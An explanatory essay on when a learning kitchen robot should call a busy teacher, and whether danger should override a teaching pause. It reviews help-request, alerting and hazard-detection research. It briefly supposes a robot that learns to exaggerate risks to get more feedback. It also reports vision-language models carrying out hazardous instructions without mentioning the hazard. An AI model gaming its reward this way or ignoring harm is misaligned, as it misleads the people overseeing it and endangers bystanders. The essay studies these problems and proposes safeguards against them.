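Learning from the movements teachers reverse could partly replace asking them how late they were. If the kitchen teacher always needs five seconds to dry their hands, they will often have to reverse the robot's last movement, and the robot will learn to call sooner. But the experts in Zhao and colleagues' simulations were programs that took control as soon as the robot called, so the simulations didn't test whether the robot adapts to a slow teacher.

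The method also uses one threshold for the whole task, which is a weakness when some items are more dangerous than others. With *β* = 0.1, ten needless calls about cups would raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7, making the robot slower to call about a knife. The best moment for learning may also be too late to prevent an injury. A teacher can wait until a gripper is about to miss a drawer handle, but needs more warning when a blade is approaching someone's arm.

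When several people are available, one can only watch while another acts. *HELP* (2026) describes two people supervising twelve robots. One watches the robots and flags those that need help, and the other takes control of those robots remotely, so neither has to keep switching tasks. Even dedicated watchers may notice different things. *Attune* (2026) recorded people's gaze as they watched several robots and found varied patterns, so a kitchen robot shouldn't assume that a movement one teacher would notice will attract another's attention.

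### Questions during the job or afterwards

A call interrupts whatever the teacher is doing, so some questions might be better left until later. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared asking during a task with asking afterwards. Eighteen people wearing smart glasses tidied everyday objects in a simulated home. The aim was to teach a household robot facts such as who owned a cup and what they drank from it. In one round, people volunteered whatever they thought the robot should know. In another, the system asked questions after the tidying, and in a third, it asked them while people tidied. People rated several burdens from 1 to 7.

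| How the teaching worked | Working out what to teach | Having to recall what they had done | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| People volunteered information | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Questions after the job | 2.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Questions during the job | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The robot's questions made it easier to know what to teach, and answering them during the job left people less to remember. The evidence that questions during the job were more disruptive is tentative, because the overall test for interruption was not significant (*p* = 0.096). Eleven of the 18 people liked questions during the job best, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to volunteer information.

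The interviews explain some of the disagreement. One person accepted interruptions because they worried they would leave something out without them. Another had already moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. A third wanted a way to pause the questions when busy, which the "no questions" button on the kitchen handset provides.

None of the questions concerned danger, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of what the system learned. Their way of choosing questions would also be a poor way to choose warnings. The system scores each question from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the person is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the robot, then multiplies the scores. If the kitchen teacher is scrubbing a pan, a question about a knife at the other end of the counter scores 0 for relevance, so its total is 0 however useful the answer would be. That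 is fine for a question about who owns a mug, but the teacher needs a warning about the knife precisely because they are busy with something else.

### Reaching a teacher who is looking away

*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) tested ways of getting a distracted teacher's attention. Ten people used a joystick to guide a robot arm while playing a game in which they followed a moving target with a mouse. The game was on a screen at right angles to the robot, so they couldn't watch both at once.

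The robot had a list of possible goals, such as different shelves for a cup, and estimated the probability *b*(*g*) of each goal *g* from the person's joystick movements. It called for help when this sum passed a threshold:

*C*(*s*) = the sum over all goals of *b*(*g*) × [*Q*g(*s*, *a*g) − *Q*g(*s*, *a*r)]

Here *a*g is the best action for goal *g*, and *a*r is the action the robot would take on its own. The value *Q*g was the negative of the squared distance to the goal after the action. The sum is therefore large when the robot is unsure of the goal and a wrong guess would take it well off course.

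Suppose the arm is carrying a cup towards two equally likely shelves, one 20 centimetres above its present height and the other 20 centimetres below. It moves 10 centimetres at a time. When the arm is a metre from the shelves, moving straight ahead is nearly right for both, and *C* is about 40. When the arm is 10 centimetres away, *C* is about 247 because the robot now has to choose. With a threshold of 100, the robot would leave the person alone at first and call them just before it has to choose.

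The study compared four ways of communicating: text and a display on the game screen, an augmented-reality headset that showed the robot's likely paths, a wristband that squeezed and vibrated, and the headset and wristband together. People scored higher in the game with the wristband, with or without the headset, than with either visual method alone. With both devices, they also spent the least time on the joystick and taught the robot most efficiently. The headset by itself didn't reduce joystick time, probably because its pictures didn't help people who were looking at the game.

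A wristband could warn a teacher who is busy at the sink, since people in Mullen and colleagues' study always responded to its signals. But the researchers measured joystick time, game scores and what the robot learned, not collisions or reaction times. The experiment was also short and had ten participants, so it can't show whether a teacher would still respond after a month of the wristband squeezing needlessly.

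The rule for calling comes closer to measuring danger than Active AMPS does, because it accounts for how much worse the robot's choice might be. However, it measures distance from a goal rather than harm. If the robot in the example became 95% sure of the upper shelf, *C* would drop to about 35 and the robot wouldn't call, even if the remaining 5% involved hitting somebody's hand. The designer would have to include injuries in *Q* and ensure the list of goals covered the safe alternatives.

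### Starting only jobs that someone can help with

A robot can also avoid bad interruptions by not starting work that will need help from a busy person. Siwek and Świetlicka studied this in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), using a simulation based on 33,079 transport requests recorded at a German hospital. Two simulated robots could carry specimens, medicines and supplies, but a person had to load each robot, receive the delivery and sometimes clean the robot afterwards.

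One dispatch rule calculated how late every waiting delivery would be with and without a robot, then selected the option with the least lateness. Where the hospital's transporters had to help the robots, 46% of robot missions began when no transporter was idle, compared with 18% when the simulation sent out about as many robots at random. The rule did worse because a robot seems most useful when the queue is long, which is also when the staff who must load it are busy.

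Siwek and Świetlicka then added an availability gate, which let a robot start only if the latest reports showed idle workers to load it and to receive the delivery.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Robot missions per day | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Calls to staff per day | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Time robots spent waiting for people, per day | 36 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Missions that began with no idle transporter | 46% | 21% |
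| Staff time saved per day | 11.9 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

The gate nearly halved the calls and made deliveries slightly more punctual. Most of this came from using the robots less, and each mission still needed about two and a half calls. Some missions still began when no transporter was idle, because the reports could be ten minutes old.

The simulation contained no injuries, and its staff answered every call, so it can't show what happens when somebody ignores a robot that urgently needs help. The robots also weren't learning. But the gate suggests a sensible rule for the kitchen. Before lifting a hot pan that it may need help with, the robot could check whether the teacher is free, and leave the pan on the stove if they aren't. If the pan begins to slip once the robot has lifted it, the robot has to call the teacher however busy they are.

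## The argument that risk must override a pause

A slipping pan is one reason a robot might have to call a teacher who has asked for quiet. Active AMPS doesn't allow for this, because its minimum gap between calls has no exception for danger. The case for such an exception depends on five claims:

1. A teaching pause withdraws feedback. It doesn't give consent to harm.
2. The teacher can give a missed lesson later, but some harms are permanent.
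3. A teacher who has paused often can't see the danger, and the robot sometimes can.
4. The robot can recognise enough of these cases to be useful.
5. Overrides can be rare enough that people still respond to them.

If all five claims are true, a pause may stop a robot from asking questions about teaching, but it must not stop the robot from responding to danger, whether by halting, alerting the teacher or both. The claims about what a robot can recognise and how people respond to alarms are the hardest to defend.

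### What the teacher agrees to by pausing

A teacher who presses "pause" and turns to the sink has only told the robot not to expect feedback for a while. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) compares robots with guide dogs, which learn to refuse a command to walk forward when a car is coming. Its model separates standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe, from what the handler wants now. The robot works out the person's plan and checks it against both. If there is a conflict, it can suggest another plan, ask a question or override the command. In the kitchen, a pause changes what the teacher wants for now, but the standing goal of safety still applies. Overriding a pause is also milder than the dog's refusal, because the teacher never ordered the dangerous movement.

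But the teacher may have knowingly accepted the risk. Perhaps they watched the robot carry knives all morning, decided it was careful enough and pressed "pause" so they could concentrate. Alerting them about every knife would then mean second-guessing a decision that was theirs to make.

This is a good objection when the teacher knew about the risk and it affects only them or their belongings. The teacher may reasonably decide that saving a plate from a chip isn't worth an interruption. But a decision they made in an empty kitchen doesn't cover a toddler who comes in ten minutes later, and they can't accept a risk on behalf of a guest who doesn't know about it.

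The robot could record which risks the teacher has accepted and call only if something changes. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) built a similar robot controller in *Tripwire*. An AI model writes a short program that checks for trouble, such as a person coming close. If the model decides that a nearby person isn't in the way, it can rewrite the program to react only if they come closer. If the kitchen teacher said, "I know about the knife," the robot could stay quiet until somebody approached it.

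### Missed lessons and permanent harm

If the teacher misses the robot's first attempt to put away a colander, they can judge the second. Hu and colleagues suggest that, with the user's permission, a system could save cues about what happened and show them when it asks its question later. Later feedback can't undo damage, though. Engineers can restore an earlier version of a robot's software, but this won't heal a burn or, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out, repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper.

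The override shouldn't cover everything that might go wrong. Spilled water is easy to mop up, but it justifies overriding a pause if someone could slip on it. A cup on the wrong shelf can wait. The robot may also miss a chance to learn during a pause. A visiting aunt who knows which dishes are heatproof may go home before the pause ends, but the robot can leave the dishes in the rack until it finds someone else who knows.

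### What the robot can notice

The teacher at the sink has their back to the arm, but the robot's cameras may be pointing at the knife. Mirsky gives the similar example of a remotely controlled robot that detects an obstacle its operator doesn't know about. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models this as a game between a human leader and a follower who knows more about the hazards. The follower's best strategy prevents harm even when no safe path leads to the goal. The paper acknowledges that real environments change, so an action that was safe a minute ago may now be harmful.

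The teacher may also know things the robot doesn't, for instance that the child is at school. But the argument only requires that the robot sometimes notices a danger the teacher has missed.

A more worrying problem is that a robot that can't put a knife away safely may also fail to detect that it has left the knife somewhere dangerous. If its camera can't distinguish the blade from the handle, its policy and its warning system may fail together. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* notes that AI systems make mistakes in real applications.

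Chen and colleagues' results suggest that robots can detect many dangers, though far from all. They tested robots in 168 simulated kitchen scenes where a person got in the way, moved objects or worked nearby. On its own, the best of four robot policies touched the person in about half of its runs. The researchers then gave an AI model control of that policy. Among scenes that the robot could complete with nobody there, 61.3% of runs were free of contact when the model could reconsider only after the current action ended, compared with 81.3% when its watching program could interrupt the action. The figure fell back to 61.3% when the model could not update its first watching program.

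Contact in nearly one run in five is too much for a robot carrying a knife. But an imperfect detector can still be worth having, because a danger it misses is usually no worse than it would have been without a detector. However, a teacher who relies on the detector may become less careful, perhaps leaving the robot alone with a child. An override could then increase the total harm even though each alert was useful.

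### When an alert is worth the interruption

Let *p* be the probability of harm, *H* its cost, *e* the share of that cost an alert would avert on average, and *c* the cost of interrupting the teacher. Without an alert, the expected loss is *pH*. With one, it is *c* + (1 − *e*)*pH*. The robot should therefore alert the teacher if:

*p* × *H* × *e* > *c*

Suppose interrupting a teacher who is free does 1 unit of harm (*c* = 1), a serious cut is 1,000 times as bad, and *e* is 0.8 because the teacher usually arrives in time. The robot should then call when *p* is above 1/(1,000 × 0.8), or 0.125%. If the teacher has paused because they are busy, *c* might rise to 5, which raises the threshold to 0.625%.

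| | Teacher free, *c* = 1 | Teaching pause, *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut needed for an alert | Over 0.125% (1 in 800) | Over 0.625% (1 in 160) |
| A 0.3% chance of a cut | Alert | No alert |
| A 2% chance of a cut | Alert | Alert |
| A teaching question worth 2 | Ask | Don't ask |

The pause raises the risk needed to justify an alert, but a certain cut would still justify one. Silence would be right in that case only if the penalty for interrupting were above 800, which is 160 times the penalty during this pause.

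*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes a more general rule of this kind and applies it to email. The system estimates what the user is doing from evidence such as their calendar, office sounds and computer use. It then averages the cost of an interruption over the possibilities, weighted by their probability. If the kitchen teacher is 75% likely to be rinsing cups (cost 3) and 25% likely to be carrying boiling water (cost 11), then *c* is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 11 = 5.

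Horvitz and colleagues also compare alerting the user now with letting them find out later on their own. For the kitchen robot, *p* should therefore include only harm that could happen before the teacher would look round anyway. Suppose a knife on the edge of the counter has a 0.05% chance per minute of cutting someone. If the teacher will look round in 10 minutes, *p* is about 0.5% and the robot should stay quiet. If the teacher won't look round for 20 minutes, *p* is about 1% and the robot should call them.

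The robot shouldn't use the same calculation to decide whether to ask teaching questions during a pause. Horvitz and colleagues point out that several messages together can justify an interruption that none of them would justify alone. Three teaching questions worth 2 each are worth 6 together, so the robot might interrupt the teacher to ask where the mugs go. A teacher who presses "pause" has already ruled out such interruptions. The robot should save its teaching questions, however valuable, until the pause ends and use the calculation only for harm.

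### Halting before calling anyone

A robot can often halt without taking up anyone's attention. Suppose a needless halt counts as a loss of 0.1, for a few seconds of the robot's time, and a halt averts 95% of the expected harm. Halting is then worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1/(1,000 × 0.95), or about 0.01%. This is about one-sixtieth of the threshold for an alert during the pause.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz considers a program that can do nothing, ask the user or act. The program typically needs to be surer before it acts than before it asks, because an unwanted question does less damage than an unwanted action. But a robot with a busy teacher often needs to be less sure to halt than to call the teacher, because a needless halt is less of a nuisance than a needless call.

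A halt may also make the call unnecessary. If the chance of a cut is 2%, halting reduces it to 0.1%, well below the 0.625% needed for an alert. The robot can wait quietly, with a light to show that it has stopped, until the danger passes or the teacher turns round.

Chen and colleagues' robot halts before its AI model works out what happened. On their real robot, each check for trouble took 0.24 seconds on average, while a decision by the model took 4.3 seconds. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second would travel about 6 centimetres during a check and more than a metre during a decision. After halting, the robot can wait, carry on or get out of the way. In one simulated run, it backed away from a person who was mopping and then finished its task.

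The researchers also had the real robot hang up a mug and a towel while a person blocked its arm or moved the target. It finished the task in 25 of 40 trials, compared with 5 of 40 when the model could reconsider only after each action ended. The trials didn't measure whether the robot would have hurt anyone, but they show that a robot can respond to a person without asking a teacher for help.

### When halting is dangerous

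The low threshold for halting assumes that the robot is safe once it stops. That isn't always true.

| Situation | Effect of a halt | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is about to swing a knife past a child | Removes most of the danger | Halt, and alert the teacher if the child comes closer |
| A hot pan is slipping from the gripper | The pan may fall | Lower it onto a safe surface and alert the teacher |
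| The robot is helping someone out of a chair | The person is stuck half standing and may fall | Keep supporting them, lower them slowly and alert the teacher |
| A knife is already on the edge of the counter | None, because the knife is still there | Move it in a way the teacher has approved, or alert the teacher |

For the hot pan, suppose the chance of a serious burn is 20% if the robot freezes, 5% if it carries the pan to the planned place and 1% if it lowers the pan onto the stove beside it. With *H* = 1,000, the expected losses are 200, 50 and 10, so the robot should lower the pan. A 1% risk is still above the alert threshold, so the robot should call the teacher at the same time.

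Supporting a person is harder. If the arm relaxes, they may fall, and if it locks, they may be unable to hold the position for long. If the danger comes from a failing motor, the robot may not be able to lower them either. The designer has to plan for this. As with the hospital robots that waited for idle staff, it would be sensible to begin such a lift during a pause only if someone is free to help.

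The override should therefore bring the robot to the safest state it can reach, which often means stopping but sometimes means continuing to move.

### Interrupting someone who is busy

An alert can itself cause an injury if it startles someone who is slicing onions or carrying boiling water. The robot can include this risk in *c*, the cost of interrupting. A 1% chance that a sudden alarm will cause a burn with a cost of 500 would add 5 to *c*. During the pause, *c* would rise from 5 to 10 and the threshold for an alert would double to 1.25%. The 1% is only a guess, and the research on delicate work doesn't provide a better figure.

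Studies disagree about how noise and interruptions affect surgeons' delicate work. In *Impact of Acoustic and Interactive Disruptive Factors during Robot-Assisted Surgery*, 42 surgeons used a robotic-surgery simulator. An interactive disruption made them slower and lowered their scores in a basic exercise, while an acoustic one made no significant difference in an advanced exercise. The exercises were different, so this doesn't prove that sound is less disruptive. But Rogers, Palmerton and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Various OR Noise on Fine Motor Skills, Cognition, and Mood*, also found that typical operating-room noise didn't affect the dexterity of 37 people, although it did impair their verbal learning and delayed memory.

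In a simulated spinal procedure, *Intraoperative dynamics of workflow disruptions and surgeons' technical performance failures* found no link between disruptions and the mistakes that immediately followed. But *A Concern for Intraoperative Distractions and Interference* cites experiments in which distractions worsened performance. Background noise and ordinary disruptions also differ from a sudden alarm behind someone holding a knife.

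The evidence that interruptions make people lose their place is stronger. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym*, people made about three and a half times as many errors in the order of steps after long interruptions as after short ones. The timing of an interruption also matters. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people took between 485 and 639 milliseconds longer than usual to resume, depending on which step came next. A delay of half a second matters little in a kitchen, but someone who loses their place could forget to turn off the gas. The robot should therefore keep an alert brief and ask for one thing, such as "Please move the knife by the toaster," and it can explain later.

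Frequent interruptions can slow people down even when nobody is interrupting them. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had people repeat a five-step task from memory and interrupted either 25% or 75% of the rounds, once or three times each. Both 75% groups resumed faster and more accurately than the group with the fewest interruptions. But the group with the most interruptions was slower than all the others in uninterrupted rounds. The researchers attribute this to people preparing for the next interruption. If the same happens in the kitchen, a robot that calls often will slow the washing-up even when it isn't calling.

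People may also dislike an interruption that does little measurable harm. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, asked 30 people to remember ten words while walking to a workstation. On the way, a robot sometimes asked where they were going. People recalled about 75% of the words with or without a question, but rated the robot as less helpful when it asked one. The round without questions always came first, which may have affected the ratings. Annoyance still matters for safety, because an annoyed teacher may switch the alerts off.

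### Alarms that people learn to ignore

In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an intensive-care nurse describes how a patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the alarm, so the staff didn't notice in time. They resuscitated the patient, whose recovery was "less than ideal". If a teaching pause also silenced warnings, a teacher facing the sink in a kitchen could miss a danger in the same way.

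But hospital staff often silence alarms because so few matter. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. In a study cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue had led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, also associates it with mistrust and slower responses. According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, the greatest danger is that staff come to assume, without thinking about it, that any given alarm is probably not life-threatening.

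This is a serious problem for the decision rule. When *p* is 0.625%, 159 out of 160 alerts would be about a danger that would not have hurt anyone. If the teacher began to ignore alerts and *e* fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the threshold would rise to 2.5%, and the robot would no longer warn them about a 1% or 2% chance of a serious cut.

The rule also treats each alert separately, so it leaves out how a false alarm affects the teacher's response to later alerts. Suppose each false alarm lowers *e* by 0.01 for the next month, and the sum of *p* × *H* over that month's dangers is 300. Each false alarm then adds 0.01 × 300 = 3 to *c*, which raises *c* from 5 to 8 and the threshold from 0.625% to 1%.

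The kitchen robot has some advantages over a hospital monitor. A teacher who turns round and sees a blade over the edge of the counter will probably think the alert was justified, even if nobody would have touched the knife. The robot can also halt first, which should prevent many alerts, and it can reserve one sound for danger. Alarms in an intensive-care unit may sound hundreds of times a day, whereas a home robot might need to call only a few times a week. Overrides could therefore plausibly be rare enough for people to heed them, but this depends on how well the robot estimates risk. A fixed limit on calls would be a poor way to keep them rare, because the robot might reach the limit before a pan began to slip.

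### Keeping the teacher in control

An override takes some control away from the teacher. Mirsky warns that a robot which goes against a person's intuition may lose their trust, even if the outcome is good. Mirsky also warns that it becomes harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. People could also exploit the robot's ability to disobey. Mirsky recommends clear limits on when a robot may act by itself, and says human designers should keep control of the thresholds.

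When risk overrides a teaching pause, the robot can be limited to halting, making the situation safer and alerting the teacher, and it may not resume the lesson. The teacher could tell it to ignore risks to their own plates, but could not turn off warnings about injuries to other people. A teacher who wants complete silence can press "hold still", which leaves the robot much less to warn them about.

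The robot could also misuse the override. If the teacher returns for every alert and gives feedback while there, the robot may learn to exaggerate risks to get more feedback. Designers can reduce this incentive by keeping the risk estimate separate from the reward and by blocking teaching questions after an alert until the teacher ends the pause.

### What researchers have compared

No published study appears to have compared teaching pauses with and without a risk override. The closest work tests parts of the idea. In *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks* (2024), a robot in training works by itself until its estimate of collision risk passes a threshold, then asks a person to take over. The robot interrupts because of danger, but the person hasn't asked for a pause. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*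 (2018) studied a robot that needed help from people doing a mock assembly job and tried to choose good moments to interrupt them. It didn't test whether danger should override a request for quiet. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* leaves user studies of trust in overrides for later.

A direct comparison would need harmless substitutes for the hazards, such as a rubber knife, and teachers who were actually busy. It would also have to last for weeks, because a single session can't show whether people start to ignore the alerts. Besides missed dangers and needless calls, the researchers should record how often teachers check the robot without being alerted. If teachers with an override check much less often, some of the override's benefit will be lost.

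## How a robot estimates risk and breaks a pause

A robot needs a usable estimate of risk to override a pause sensibly. Instead of risk, many robots that call for help measure novelty, which is how much a situation differs from the training data, or uncertainty about which action to take. Engineers often use these measures because they can compute both without examples of accidents.

Suppose the kitchen robot is reaching for the bread knife, as it has done hundreds of times, when a child who is often in the kitchen reaches for it too. The scene is familiar and the policy's confidence in its next movement is high, but the child could be cut within a second.

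| Situation | Novelty | Uncertainty | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purple plate, the same shape as the white ones | High | Low | Low |
| A familiar cup that could go on either of two shelves | Low | High | Low |
| An unfamiliar pan of hot oil, with no obvious place to grip it | High | High | High |
| The bread knife, with the child reaching for it | Low | Low | High |

A robot that called only when novelty or uncertainty was high would call about the plate and the cup but not about the child.

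### Asking for help within a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added a measure of risk for this reason. They point out that a familiar task can have a stage with little room for error, such as moving a utensil close to somebody's mouth. Their method works like this:

1. A person demonstrates the task. The program trains several policies, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations.
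2. In each new situation, the program compares the actions these policies propose. The variance among them is its measure of novelty, since policies tend to disagree where they have few examples to copy.
3. A separate network estimates *Q*, the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. The risk is 1 − *Q*.
4. The person chooses a budget *α*, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. The program sets the two thresholds so that a share *α* of the situations visited so far lies above each one.
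5. The robot hands over control when either threshold is passed.
6. It takes control back when its own proposed actions are close to the person's and the risk is below the median of past situations.

In a simulation, the trained robot threaded a ring over a cylinder by itself in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 with HG-DAgger, where the person decides when to step in, and in 49 when the researchers removed either the novelty test or the risk test.

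Ten people then supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs. With the next best method that let people play, the figures were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs. But the researchers told the players to stop the game whenever a robot called for help, so the study can't show how often a busy person would ignore a call.

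During training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger (0.88 times per successful attempt versus 1.49) but needed more human actions (43.6 versus 20.3). If each interruption also takes *L* time steps of switching, the totals are 0.88*L* + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49*L* + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore takes less of the person's time only if *L* is above about 38, although this leaves out the constant watching that HG-DAgger requires. Switching could easily take longer than that if the person has to dry their hands and cross the kitchen.

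The method has a serious weakness as a trigger for a risk override, because its "risk" is the probability of failing the task. If the task is to empty the rack, the robot succeeds even if it leaves the knife on the edge of the counter.

The budget is also a poor way to set a safety threshold. The threshold it sets is relative, so a robot with a 1% budget will call for help in roughly the riskiest 1% of situations, whether they involve cups or knives. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when people are less available. If pressing "pause" set the budget to zero, the threshold would rise to the highest risk the robot had ever recorded. After one near miss with a knife, the robot would not call for help with anything less risky.

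### Sharing a few people among many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers a fleet of robots that share a few human supervisors. At each time step, the program gives every robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores.

The scores depend mainly on constraint violations, risk and uncertainty. A constraint violation is a fault that a robot can't recover from by itself, such as falling over. Risk is the probability of a constraint violation. Uncertainty is the disagreement among policies, which ThriftyDAgger treats as novelty.

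| Ordering | Who gets help first | Who gets help next |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint only | Robots that have violated a constraint | Nobody |
| Uncertainty, constraint | The most uncertain robots | Robots that have violated a constraint |
| Uncertainty combined with likely task failure, then constraint | Robots with the highest combined score | Robots that have violated a constraint |
| Constraint, uncertainty, risk (C.U.R.) | Robots that have violated a constraint | Uncertain robots, then those at risk of a violation |

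The researchers' own proposal, C.U.R., ignores violations for a while at the start of training, so that people spend their time teaching instead of picking up robots that will soon fall over again.

In simulations with 100 robots and ten simulated supervisors, C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the other methods. The researchers also ran the trained policies without further teaching:

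| Task | C.U.R.: successes / violations | Uncertainty, constraint | Random choice of robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 771 / 289 | 618 / 570 | 746 / 340 |
| Four-legged walking | 257 / 64 | 257 / 109 | 207 / 232 |
| Turning a cube in a robotic hand | 6,033 / 2,344 | 3,032 / 1,765 | 7,360 / 2,954 |

C.U.R. did best at walking, but on the cube task even random allocation led to more successes. In a test with four real robot arms and two remote supervisors, C.U.R. was slightly ahead. The researchers think uncertainty was less useful there because people often choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. A robot that copies them becomes uncertain even when it doesn't need help, like the kitchen robot with a cup that could go on either shelf.

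Fleet-DAgger's definition of risk is closer to harm than ThriftyDAgger's, provided the designer lists the right constraints. But C.U.R. ranks risk last. Suppose three kitchen robots need help: one is stuck after dropping a plate, one is unsure about a colander, and one is moving a knife towards a child. C.U.R. sends the only free person to the robot that dropped the plate. This ranking may suit a warehouse where the goal is to keep robots working, but a safety override has to send that person to the robot with the knife first.

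Learning to predict violations also requires examples of them. For the cube task, the researchers collected 19,954 steps containing 47 violations, then oversampled the violations until they made up a quarter of each training batch. A kitchen robot cannot be trained on real knife injuries, so it would have to learn from simulations and near misses. Oversampling can make the risk estimates too high to use directly as probabilities.

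### Learning when help is useful

More recent methods learn whether a call is worth making. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot that explores unfamiliar places and sometimes gets stuck. From its recent movements and a map of nearby obstacles, the program learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much a person's help would add. It learns when to call from 134 recorded missions, with these rewards:

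- The robot gains 1 for each step on which it explores new ground and loses 1 otherwise.
- A call that leads to helpful guidance earns between 6 and 11, depending on how much new ground follows.
- A call that nobody answers earns 1 if the robot stays stuck and loses 1 if it gets moving by itself.

In simulation, with guidance modelled on novices, the robot explored 217 square metres and took 41 seconds to recover after a call. A simpler robot that called whenever it had barely moved or found no new ground for a set time explored 190 square metres and took 101 seconds to recover.

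Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while checking the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions.

| | No alerts | Alerts from fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

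Trust in the robot and the perceived usefulness of the alerts did not differ significantly. The study is good evidence that a robot can call a busy person less often and get more out of each call. However, the rewards measure exploration, not safety. If the kitchen robot called about a child near a knife and nobody came, but the child wandered off and the robot carried on, it would lose a point and learn not to call next time. A program like this could choose when to ask for guidance, but a separate one should decide when to warn of danger.

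In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the human help with an automated agent. The agent chooses between the learner's own policy and two kinds of assistance: a movement back to the path of a successful demonstration, or a scripted plan of simple steps such as "open the gripper". It learns which choice leads to the most reward, with a small penalty each time it uses assistance. A person can still override everything.

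On five tasks with a real arm, such as folding a towel and plugging in a USB connector, the trained policies succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best alternatives. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 14.3% for the alternative that needed them least. Automated help was common, with some form of assistance in control for 56% of the steps. On one task, though, the agent gradually handed over control as the learner improved, and the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

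The 0.77% includes only the time people spent steering, not the time they spent watching. According to Lin and colleagues, most human takeovers came early in training, when the learner could enter unsafe states, so somebody had to notice those states. The agent also withholds assistance from time to time to measure how much the learner has improved. A kitchen robot should postpone these trials until the pause ends.

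### Checking for danger separately

A model can judge an instruction risky when asked about it, yet still carry it out when controlling a robot. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve vision-language models, which take images and text as input, in 91 hazardous simulated scenes. In one, the robot was told to close a microwave when a cat was in the path of the door. When asked directly, ten models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of attempts. Harm occurred in 37% of all attempts, and in about half of those, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

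The models did worst at dangers that come from leaving something in the wrong place. When the task was to put medicine or a cleaning product near food or within reach of a baby or a kitten, they refused only 6.7% of the time. A knife left on the edge of a counter is the same kind of danger.

These results support using a separate program, with no task to finish, to answer the question "Could this hurt anyone?" But the researchers asked the models for risk judgements only about hazardous scenes, so the test doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

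A separate check should also look ahead. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained one program to recognise failures from camera images, then a second to predict how the first one's internal representation would change if the robot carried out its next few actions. The monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk is too high. On four sets of simulated tasks, it scored higher than the existing monitors on a measure that combines accuracy with early warning. For the kitchen robot, the prediction could show that closing the gripper is dangerous before the gripper starts to move. But the training labels recorded only whether an attempt succeeded, so the designer would also need examples of harm.

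### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 states is dangerous, and the detector catches 95% of the dangerous states and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. In 100,000 states:

- 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are safe, and it flags 1,998 of them.

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (about 4.5%) are correct. If the robot checks once a second, it will raise about 72 false alarms an hour, though many may come from the same scene.

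| Share of states that are dangerous | Dangers caught | Safe states flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 2% | 32% |

Flagging fewer safe states raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching almost every danger does. Detectors tested on household hazards do worse on false alarms than the one in the example. In *HazardArena* (2026), a vision-language model checking the robot's tasks caught 87% of unsafe scenes and flagged 15% of safe ones. If 1 scene in 1,000 were unsafe, about 0.6% of its alarms would be correct.

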